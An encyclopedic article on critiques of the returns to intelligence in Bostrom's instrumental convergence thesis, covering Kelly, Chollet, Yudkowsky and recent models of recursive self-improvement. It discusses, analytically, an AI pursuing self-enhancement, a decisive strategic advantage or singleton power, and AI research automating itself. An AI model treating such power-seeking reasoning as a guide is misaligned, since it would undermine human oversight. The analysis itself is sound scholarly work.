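# Critiques of the returns to intelligence and technology in the case for convergent cognitive enhancement

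## When it pays an agent to become smarter or improve its technology

Instrumental convergence, a thesis in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that agents with very different aims would still share many intermediate aims, because some things help with almost any project. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the thesis its best-known form in 2012, after two papers by Stephen Omohundro on a similar idea. Bostrom's list of shared aims includes better thinking and better technology. How hard an agent would pursue either depends on how much it would gain. In the usual picture of superintelligence (AI whose abilities far exceed any human's), extra intelligence brings large gains quickly, and may bring the most to whoever gets it first. Kevin Kelly, François Chollet, Robin Hanson and Ben Garfinkel have each disputed some part of that picture.

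### Final goals and instrumental goals

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. Someone who wants to see her sister may want a train ticket, but if her sister turns up at the door, she no longer has that reason to want the ticket.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, even silly ones such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating decimals of pi forever. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a very intelligent agent need not be wise or kind. He thought such agents would still be somewhat predictable, because the sand counter and the pi calculator would both make more progress if they survived, kept their goals, thought well and had good tools and plenty of resources. A commentary from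 IEET, a technology ethics institute, compares these shared means to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks" in evolution. For example, unrelated lineages keep evolving eyesight because it helps in nearly every environment.

### Bostrom's argument for cognitive enhancement

Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, which make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals. According to the cognitive enhancement thesis, we should therefore expect many types of agent to want better reasoning and, for similar reasons, more knowledge.

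A standard measure of the value of a piece of information is what an agent can expect to gain if it decides with the information, minus what it can expect to gain if it decides without it. Suppose a prize of 100 lies behind one of two doors, with even odds. An agent that guesses can expect 50, and an agent that knows the right door gets 100, so the knowledge is worth 50. The agent benefits from buying it only if the price is below 50. The knowledge is worth nothing to an agent that has resolved never to open either door.

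In this simple model, information never has negative value because the agent can always ignore it, a general result that decision theorists call Good's theorem, after I. J. Good. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, extends the reasoning to an agent that improves its own cognition to learn more from the evidence it already has. If the improvement is free, every plan the agent had before is still available. But as Tarsney points out, information is almost never free, and most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

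Bostrom's section on cognitive enhancement consists largely of qualifications. Some improvements are useless to the agent. For example, an agent might assign a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance to no rain. A bookmaker could sell it a ticket on each outcome for 60, with the winning ticket paying 100, and make a certain profit of 20. Fixing the inconsistency would prevent this loss, but an agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by leaving it alone.

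An agent that can get reliable expert advice may also have little need for its own intelligence or knowledge. Enhancement takes time, effort, storage and processing, so an agent may prefer less of it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Some agents may want to remain ignorant of certain facts, or may benefit from ignorance because other agents can see what they know and react to it.

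Bostrom names a special case in which he expects a rational agent to place a very high value on enhancement. The agent's final goals must be fairly unbounded, meaning there is always more of what it wants. It must also be in a position to become the first superintelligence, and so perhaps to gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to shape the future against all opposition. He is most confident about this case, but its conditions are demanding, and an agent with modest goals or many equals doesn't meet them.

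### Bostrom's argument for better technology

In his companion thesis, technological perfection, Bostrom defines better technology as a more efficient way of turning inputs into outputs that the agent values. A software agent might want algorithms that let it think faster on the same hardware, in which case better technology and better thinking are much the same. An agent that builds things might want engineering methods that use less material and energy.

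Better technology also takes resources and effort, which Bostrom says go not only into inventing it but also into obtaining it, learning to use it, and integrating it with whatever is already in use. He also stresses that a technology is only better from somebody's point of view. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who stood to lose their trade may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them.

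An agent without rivals, which Bostrom calls a singleton, again has the strongest reasons to want technology. He expects it to want the means to shape the world as it prefers, probably including self-replicating spacecraft and very precise manufacturing. But he says it might still forgo a technology if it foresaw no use for it, cared too little about the distant future to invest in it, or feared that the technology would threaten the singleton's stability. It would also lack one of the most common human motives for developing weapons, the fear that somebody else will get them first.

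### The direction of the incentive and its size

Bostrom's definition of a convergent goal moves from the claim that something would raise an agent's chances of success to the claim that the agent is likely to pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these claims and adds a third about the degree to which the agent would pursue it. Money, for example, would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Similarly, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure.

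We can be confident about the direction of an agent's incentive to improve itself (other things equal, more ability is better than less) and still know very little about its size, meaning how much the agent would give up for the improvement. Popular statements of the thesis often give only the direction. For example, the If Anyone Builds It website says in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* that whatever you want, "you can probably better achieve it if you make yourself smarter". That may be true, but it leaves open the size of the incentive.

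A small calculation helps. An agent has a task that needs T hours of work. It can first spend h hours improving itself, which raises its speed by a fraction g, so that the task then takes T/(1+g) hours. The detour pays if h + T/(1+g) is less than T, which rearranges to

h < T·g/(1+g)

If the gain g is 0.1, an agent should spend at most about 0.9 hours on the improvement for a 10-hour task and 909 hours for a 10,000-hour task.

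| Gain in speed | Most it is worth spending on a 10-hour task | Most it is worth spending on a 10,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 minutes | 99 hours |
| 10% | 55 minutes | 909 hours |
| 100% | 5 hours | 5,000 hours |
| 1,000% | 9.1 hours | 9,091 hours |

The size of the task matters at least as much as the size of the gain. No speed-up can save more hours than the task would take. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Self-improvement would only delay the delivery. But a 1% gain in speed would save more than two working weeks for an agent with 10,000 hours of work ahead of it.

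The same limit applies to open-ended goals. If an agent wants to calculate as many decimals of pi as it can in T hours, using h of those hours to become faster by a fraction g is worthwhile when (T − h)(1 + g) > T. Over a million hours, or about 114 years, a 10% gain in speed would justify up to 90,909 hours of self-improvement.

Now suppose that returns diminish. The first 10% gain takes 100 hours to achieve, and each further 10% gain takes twice as long as the one before. On the 10,000-hour task, the first four gains save 909, 826, 751 and 683 hours. The agent should make three improvements and stop, since the fourth would take 800 hours and save only 683. It then finishes in about 8,213 hours, including the time spent on improvements. If every improvement took four times as long, it would make two. It would make none only if the first took more than 909 hours.

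Poor returns generally reduce how much enhancement is worth pursuing, but for large goals they seldom make it worthless. Bostrom similarly says that an agent might keep acquiring resources indefinitely, even with steeply declining returns, as long as acquiring more also kept getting easier.

The calculation omits the chance of failure, the alternatives, and any drawbacks that can't be measured in hours. If the attempt has only an even chance of working, the limit of 909 hours drops to about 455. If an adviser offers the same gain for 50 hours' worth of payment, the agent should hire the adviser. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib challenges the assumption that capable AI would naturally try to improve itself. Commenting on the Alignment Forum as petersalib, he explains that the improved system might not share the original's goals and would then want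 to keep its own. This is a serious drawback on Bostrom's own account, because his list also includes keeping one's final goals intact. An agent that could not rule out such a change might refuse even a large improvement that took little time. How much weight this deserves depends on how well the agent can check its successor, which the calculation can't be used to determine.

### Three questions about returns

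The example takes g as given and assumes the agent pursues its goal alone. Disputes about the returns to intelligence are mostly about what happens without those simplifications, and they conflate three questions that can have different answers.

One dispute is over how much thinking achieves in the world. If all of the 10,000 hours is spent thinking, then thinking 10% faster saves about 909 hours. If only a tenth is spent thinking and the rest is spent waiting for experiments and deliveries, it saves about 91. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that lack of intelligence is the only thing holding progress back.

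In the example, each step took twice the resources of the one before. A smarter agent might instead need fewer resources for the next step, and then it would have no obvious point at which to stop improving. Good (1965) gave the classic statement of this possibility in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has defended a version of the idea, notes that many people have since questioned Good's "unquestionably". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that the question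 to settle is how large the returns are when a system reinvests its cognitive gains in further gains. Researchers try to estimate those returns with models of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

Bostrom's special case depends on one agent pulling ahead of the others. Tarsney reaches a similar view formally, concluding that convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. It may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world of many powers, where even the strongest cannot hope for nearly that much power.

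A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the others. AI research could accelerate everywhere at once without giving anyone a lead. A system could also become far better at thinking and still have to wait months for the result of a clinical trial.

The four critics object to different parts of the case. Kelly, a writer on technology, objects in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can be turned up like the volume of a sound. Chollet, an AI researcher, holds that the current bottleneck is our environment, not our brain, in a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson, an economist, expects AI progress to come mainly from the world economy rather than from one system's work on itself. Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reexamined the classic arguments for AI risk and argued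 that they rely on a sudden jump in ability for which there is little evidence.

Most of these critics were attacking the intelligence explosion, or the case for AI risk as a whole, rather than Bostrom's thesis by name. Chollet's essay, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, begins with Good's passage. Kelly begins the version on his own site, The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), with a question he hears at every talk, whether AIs will take all our jobs and resources and drive us extinct. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over FOOM, their name for a sudden explosion inside one project. An argument can succeed against any of these targets and still leave a weaker form of the cognitive enhancement thesis intact, since the agent in the example makes its three improvements whether or not an intelligence explosion follows. Gallow instead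 denies that randomly chosen desires favour cognitive enhancement at all, however useful intelligence would be.

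## How much thinking can achieve without experiments, tools and time

Thinking faster saves little time on a task that is mostly waiting. Kelly and Chollet both believe that solving real problems depends heavily on things other than thought. Kelly argues that minds vary and experiments are slow, and Chollet argues that any mind depends on its surroundings.

### Kelly's five counter-claims

In the 2017 essay on The Technium, Kelly lists five assumptions behind the fear of superhuman AI and sets a "heresy" against each:

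1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so it means nothing to call a machine "smarter than humans".
2. Human minds are specialised, and AI minds will be too.
3. Cost will limit the emulation of human thinking in other materials.
4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

The third and fourth of Kelly's five heresies matter least here. Kelly argues that computers can imitate any kind of thinking only if we ignore limits on time and memory, so human-like thought at a useful speed may need something like human tissue. He also knows of no physical quantity that is infinite, and asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum of intelligence. But an agent can gain from improving itself without thinking like a human or improving forever. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on Princeton CITP's technology policy blog, argues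 that all five heresies could be true and superintelligence could still exist, since it only has to outperform us.

To support his first heresy, Kelly asks us to rank animals as different as a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Nobody has evidence for such a ranking. Squirrels can remember where they put several thousand acorns, which humans can't, but are dim in other ways. Kelly expects AIs to have a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. Engineers can't optimise every dimension of a machine at once, so he thinks a general-purpose mind would be like a Swiss Army knife, passable at many jobs but worse at each than a specialised tool.

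If he is right, "becoming smarter" isn't one thing that all agents could want. Bostrom's pi-calculating agent might want faster arithmetic, while his sand-counting agent might want better eyesight, and each might have to give up other abilities to get the one it wants.

The Princeton reply compares intelligence to playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the writer at all of them, so it makes sense to call them better players. A commenter objected that we know the component skills of centre field much better than those of intelligence. That makes comparisons between minds harder, but not meaningless. Kelly's trade-offs also depend on fixed resources. A designer who can't enlarge a machine may have to give up memory for speed, but doubling the hardware may allow more of both.

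General-purpose models have since weakened the Swiss Army knife argument. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to work with the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. Still, the abilities of AI systems are oddly uneven. Reed notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that few people in 2016 would have predicted an AI that outscores Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but comes nowhere near practising law and consistently loses at noughts and crosses. Kelly was right that abilities are uneven, but he seems to have been wrong that a general system must be second-rate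 at each job.

### Thinkism and the calendar

The fifth heresy bears most directly on the returns to intelligence. Kelly first argued for it in The Technium's *Thinkism*. *Think Twice* (2013), a long reply, dates *Thinkism* to late 2008. Kelly imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and says that "not much" happens the next day.

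Kelly was responding to a scenario in which the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, solves protein folding within hours, and emails orders to laboratories that make custom proteins. Two days later it has a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly says this confuses intelligence with work. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He says physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider.

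The collider claim is too strong. People have often had everything they needed for a discovery long before they made it. *Think Twice* gives the example of hot-air balloons, which several ancient civilisations had the materials to build, although the first historic flight came in 1783. Similarly, much smarter physicists might find something new in data that existing colliders have already produced. Kelly's point would still hold for the questions that those data can't answer.

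Simulation is the obvious way around slow experiments. In 2008 Kelly replied that scientists must still test a simulation against the real process, which takes as long as that process does. In 2017 he added that a simulation can run faster than what it simulates only by leaving something out, and that a model of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. This is probably true, but useful predictions rarely need every detail. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead without simulating every atom of the Moon. The hard part is knowing which details to leave out, and for cells, learning that takes experiments.

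Kelly expects AI to accelerate scientific discovery significantly, in part by generating questions no human would ask. So the disagreement is about the size of the acceleration, which his examples don't quantify.

### Chollet's argument from situation

Chollet's 2017 essay criticizes the idea of intelligence as a "brain in jar" that can grow without limit regardless of its situation. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded.

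Chollet begins with the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist and that all intelligence is specific to particular problems.

Coin flips illustrate the theorem. Suppose that all eight sequences of three flips are equally likely. Two of them begin with two heads, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so knowing the first two flips doesn't help us predict the third. If the same is true of longer sequences, even seeing a thousand heads in a row doesn't help us predict the next flip. Learning would be useless to both humans and machines in such a world.

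Yudkowsky replies that our world is much more regular than that. If a coin has some fixed but unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely at the start, then after M heads and N tails the probability that the next flip is heads is

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After a thousand heads and no tails, it gives the next flip a 1,001/1,002 chance of heads. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for a coin with that bias, but Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips and also learns the bias of any other coin. A person is more general still, and would notice if a coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails. So some methods can be more general than others across the kinds of pattern that actually occur. The theorem doesn't rule out a method more general than ours, though refuting Chollet here doesn't show how much such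 a method would achieve.

He also argues that intelligence depends on more than the brain. He suggests that a human brain placed in an octopus might not survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and eyes in a moving head. Children who grow up outside human culture also do not develop normal human intelligence. He concludes that nobody can increase an agent's intelligence without limit by improving its brain alone, just as a factory can't raise its output only by speeding up the conveyor belt.

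Yudkowsky grants that a mind needs some experience to get from general ability to a particular skill, but he argues that it may not need much, and that this could take three days instead of three decades. Humans learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes although they did not evolve to do either, and he expects that people at a console could learn to control an octopus-like robot. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games.

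AlphaGo Zero could practise inside a computer, though, because the rules of Go are simple and completely determine who has won. Reed argues that most skills are different. There are plenty of texts about negotiation, for example, but few step-by-step records of negotiations that a model could practise on, and learning more efficiently from data doesn't help if the data don't exist. He doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because some of the data depend on the preferences of customers and rivals, which nobody knows until they act. Reed admits that part of this is a guess. He also thinks companies could get the data by deploying their models widely, so he expects superintelligence to be slower and more expensive to develop, but still possible.

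Chollet's third argument is about people with very high IQs. He says that if the brain mattered most, they would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world, but in practice they don't gain power in proportion to their intelligence.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Yudkowsky's own answer is that humans differ too little from one another to tell us much about possible minds. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. He also could not have had a complex new mental faculty that others lacked, because complex faculties are nearly universal in a species. If a faculty needs ten genetic parts and each is present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand inherits all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination strongly. Judging the limits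 of possible minds by the smartest humans would be like concluding that humans can't build rockets because the smartest chimpanzee doesn't.

Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, partly agrees with Chollet. He accepts that people who changed history typically needed more than intelligence, and mentions the sad story of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he thinks that simulating average humans, in greater numbers and at higher speed, would accelerate science.

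The evidence from IQ seems most useful for judging small improvements in intelligence. An agent that could only improve from a good scientist to a great one might gain little power. Yudkowsky gives good reasons not to extend this finding to a mind that thinks a thousand times faster, but they don't show how much such a mind would gain.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose that a share w of a project's time goes on things other than thinking, such as waiting for experiments, and that thinking becomes k times faster. The waiting still takes w of the original time and the thinking now takes (1 − w)/k, so

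speed-up = 1/(w + (1 − w)/k)

Computer scientists use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. With w = 0.4 and k = 1,000, the speed-up is 1/0.4006, or about 2.5. Even infinitely fast thought would give a speed-up of only 2.5, because the waiting alone takes 40% of the original time.

| Share of time not spent thinking (w) | Speed-up if thought is 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
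|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 40% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 2% | 2.0 | 8.5 | 48 |

The formula also implies that once thought is fast enough, an agent gains more from faster experiments than from even faster thought. With w = 0.4 and thought already 10 times faster, doubling the speed of thought raises the total speed-up from 2.2 to 2.3. Halving experiment time instead raises it to 3.8. If Kelly is right about the bottleneck, an agent has less reason to pursue cognitive enhancement beyond a certain point and more reason to want better laboratories.

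Chollet writes that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky calls this startling and imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster. Putting 50 and 1,000 into the formula gives a w of about 2%, so AI researchers would have to spend nearly all their time thinking.

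He also guesses that computers 1,000 times faster would speed up today's research by at most a factor of 5. If we treat that ceiling as an estimate, the same formula implies that researchers spend about 80% of their time waiting for computers. They can't also spend 98% of their time thinking, so the guesses are consistent only if people change how they work when one input becomes much more plentiful. Yudkowsky expects this, predicting that the faster researchers would choose smaller experiments that need less computing power.

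The value of w is not fixed. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover. If w starts at 0.4 and waiting time also falls by a factor of 100, the speed-up rises from 2.5 to about 217. A better thinker could also run experiments faster, on smaller samples, or in parallel. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once.

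Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last, or when a single experiment is slow. If a ten-year project includes an indispensable trial that lasts a year, the project will take at least a year however clever the researchers are, so the speed-up can't exceed 10. Kelly's example of extending human life may well be limited in this way, since it could require many generations of experiments on living organisms. But neither he nor his critics measured how many of those experiments a better thinker could skip.

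### Mathematics, laboratories and the economy

Mathematics is the science closest to w = 0, and AI has made great progress in it. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. Drug developers have no equivalent of a proof checker and have to wait to see what a new drug does to patients.

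On 6 October, OpenAI announced a broad set of results from one internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model attempted. They report that it fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

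These results count heavily against Chollet's claim that an AI with a superhuman brain would probably achieve no more than a smart contemporary human. He could fairly reply that the systems draw on the accumulated work of civilisation. Alpöge's proof, for example, builds on Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, but everyone else had access to the same library. The model also made no headway on about nine in ten of the problems, although it had no experiments to wait for. The difficulty of a problem can by itself limit the returns to thinking, and the bottleneck formula leaves this out.

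Kelly's examples all came from empirical science, so the proofs do not refute him. Even the physics result in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, fits his account. It concerns the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, and proving that does not require collider experiments.

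The evidence from biology is more mixed. Yudkowsky's list of things a very fast thinker might do in 2017 included solving protein folding, and AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, can now predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. This can save a laboratory the long work of determining a structure by experiment. But AlphaFold was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, and a predicted shape doesn't show whether a drug is safe. AlphaFold therefore supports *Think Twice* on the number of experiments needed and Kelly on the need for data. It doesn't show how much sooner a treatment would reach patients, which depends on the length of trials as well as the quality of ideas.

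AI's effects on the whole economy are modest so far. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He estimates that data centres have raised US GDP by 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the stock market boom, but these figures measure the effect of extra spending and leave out any productivity gains from AI. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects on productivity and attribute its recent rise mostly to earlier causes.

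Fortune (2026) reported in May that output per unit of labour had grown solidly, while growth in total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently the economy turns all its inputs into output, had been weak. Federal Reserve researchers took this to mean that individual employees were working faster but the workforce as a whole had not necessarily become more efficient. We would expect this if faster work in one place mostly led to waiting in another.

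Low use of AI could produce similar figures. If AI doubled the speed of tasks that make up 5% of working time, output per hour would rise by only about 2.6%, even with no bottleneck inside those tasks. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They expect large and lasting productivity effects, and suggest that growth may pick up over the next several years as firms learn to use AI better.

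## Whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier

In the earlier example, an agent with 10,000 hours of work stopped after three improvements because each took twice as long as the one before. Chollet thinks discoveries get harder so fast that a self-improving AI would stagnate. Evidence on this has begun to appear, because AI systems now do some of the research used to build their successors.

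### Chollet's model of a self-improving AI

The number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, according to figures Chollet (2012) cites in *The Singularity is not coming*. Yet he thinks physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before that. He says this is because the first people in a field make the big, easy discoveries and leave the rest to their successors.

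He then imagines an AI that researches AI and builds each discovery into itself. Say the first discovery is worth K, and each later one is worth less than the last by a factor f, which is greater than 1. The AI's total knowledge approaches a limit:

K + K/f + K/f² + … = K·f/(f − 1)

If f is 1.25, the total never exceeds 5K. Chollet assumes that the AI's research speed depends on its total knowledge, so its speed levels off too, while the value of each new discovery keeps shrinking. After 20 discoveries, the AI works almost five times as fast as it did after the first, but the next discovery is worth only 1.2% as much as the first. It is then progressing about 7% as fast as when it made its second discovery, and its rate of progress keeps falling towards zero.

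The result depends on how knowledge affects speed. If each discovery multiplied the AI's speed by some factor g, its rate of progress would be multiplied by g/f at every step, so progress would accelerate whenever g was larger than f. Chollet rules this out by making speed depend on a total that can't exceed a limit.

To support the claim that successive discoveries are worth less, he ran a simulation with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random required effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the most impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher contributes 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

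These figures do fall, but not by a constant factor. The first researcher contributes 2.6 times as much as the second, but the second contributes only 1.3 times as much as the third. If the first ratio had held, the third researcher would have contributed 120. The simulation's setup also made falling returns almost inevitable, because a hundred discoveries with an average impact of 50 are worth about 5,000 points altogether, and the early researchers take the ones with the most impact for the effort. Chollet himself says that with an infinite supply of discoveries, progress would be proportional to effort. He accepts that new fields open up, but assumes that their supply is finite too.

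There may well be only so much to discover about intelligence, but we can't infer from that how much is left. Chollet grants that progress could be exponential for a while if enough big discoveries remain. An AI could therefore improve exactly as his model predicts and still far surpass human ability before slowing down. He has not abandoned the argument, at least as it applies to science. A later note on the essay cites a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as supporting data.

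### Exponential inputs and linear outputs

Chollet made a broader claim in 2017, which MIRI quotes in its reply. He wrote that self-improving systems cannot make exponential progress in practice because of bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions, and that they tend to improve linearly or along an S-curve instead. Kelly made a similar point the same year. He had asked AI experts for evidence that AI's performance was growing exponentially, and concluded that only inputs such as computing power were.

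Yudkowsky answers that a graph of world GDP refutes Chollet. The world economy reinvests its output and constantly runs into bottlenecks, but people have kept finding ways around them. This is a good reply to the claim that such systems can't grow exponentially, but it is weaker support for an intelligence explosion, because an economy that grows by 3% a year takes 23 years to double, and part of that growth comes from having more people.

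Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames human bureaucracies, and would not expect a single unified agent to have the same problem. He may be right, but progress would also look linear if ideas were getting harder to find.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he argues that the growth of hominid brains over the last few million years shows increasing marginal returns to brain size, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving too. If so, Chollet is wrong to suggest that coordination problems cancel out the benefits of a bigger brain. But natural selection favors survival and reproduction, and no hominid used its larger brain to design a still larger one. The fossil record therefore doesn't show how returns behave when a system uses its gains to improve itself further.

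Part of the disagreement is about units. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI benchmarks into one score. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that a model's score rises by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. If a company increased its training compute tenfold at regular intervals, its models' scores would rise in a straight line. Kelly could call this linear progress from exponential inputs. Someone who instead measured progress by the compute needed to match a given score could call the same history exponential. Neither description shows how much each improvement helps with the next.

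### The returns parameter

Economists have a model of innovation that makes the question precise. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of performance, and let L be research effort. Then

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time the software becomes twice as good, the growth rate from the same effort falls by about 30%.

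In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that running many copies of an AI in parallel solves many problems faster, but quickly stops helping with harder ones. One way to read this is that λ is low.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that software twice as good does twice as much of it. L then grows in step with A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the returns parameter r = λ/β is greater than 1. Taking λ = 0.6 and a first doubling that lasts one year:

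| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns parameter r | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 7% shorter | 32% longer |
| Time for ten doublings | 7.5 years | 47 years |

So fully automating AI research isn't enough to cause the intelligence explosion that Good expected. In the right-hand column, machines design better machines and progress still slows down. An r above 1 also doesn't have to mean a sudden jump. With r at 1.2, software becomes about a thousand times better in 7.5 years, compared with ten years at a steady doubling rate.

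If we take the left-hand column literally, the doublings become so short that infinitely many of them fit into 15 years. No real system could do this. If training and testing a new model always took at least a month, for instance, new generations could never arrive faster than once a month. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord finds that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that the time each loop takes matters a great deal. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which the models tend to neglect.

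### When computing power is scarce

AI researchers need a lot of computing power for experiments, in addition to thought, which is the only research input considered so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments.

Suppose research effort depends equally on AI labour and on computing power for experiments, and the supply of computing power is fixed. Doubling the AI labour then raises total effort by a factor of only about 1.4. In the β = 0.5 case, each doubling of software quality would take 15% longer than the last, instead of 7% less time, and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. If extra AI labour were useless without extra experiments, each doubling would take 41% longer than the last.

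Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace experiments in AI research, but their results were inconclusive. Better software might ease the shortage by letting a company run more experiments of the same size on the same chips. But Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that many past improvements in AI software helped mainly in very large models. If the best ideas only work at a scale that nobody can afford yet, finding them sooner gains little. However, researchers may have found this kind of improvement because they were looking for it, at companies that expected to keep building larger models.

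In practice the supply of computing power isn't fixed. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. This creates a second feedback loop, which could produce acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. This loop is probably slower than the software loop, since it depends on factories and power stations.

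### Estimates of r

When growth is steady, rising research effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take software quality and research effort to be tripling each year, which gives an r of about 1.

That is right on the border, and the published estimates of software progress disagree enough to move it to either side. With research effort still tripling each year, they give:

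| Yearly improvement in AI software | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (training of the largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all methods) | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Effort may therefore be growing much faster than it was when researchers made most of these estimates.

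In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad gave several reasons to doubt that growth would accelerate. One is that good ideas become harder to find. In the most famous example, it now takes about 18 times as many researchers to keep computer chips improving at their usual pace as it did in the early 1970s. This shows that β is greater than zero, but r can still be high. The number of researchers doubled about four times and the density of chips doubled about twenty times, which would make r about 5. Chip designers also benefited from progress in other industries, so the true value is probably lower, but the returns are still very good.

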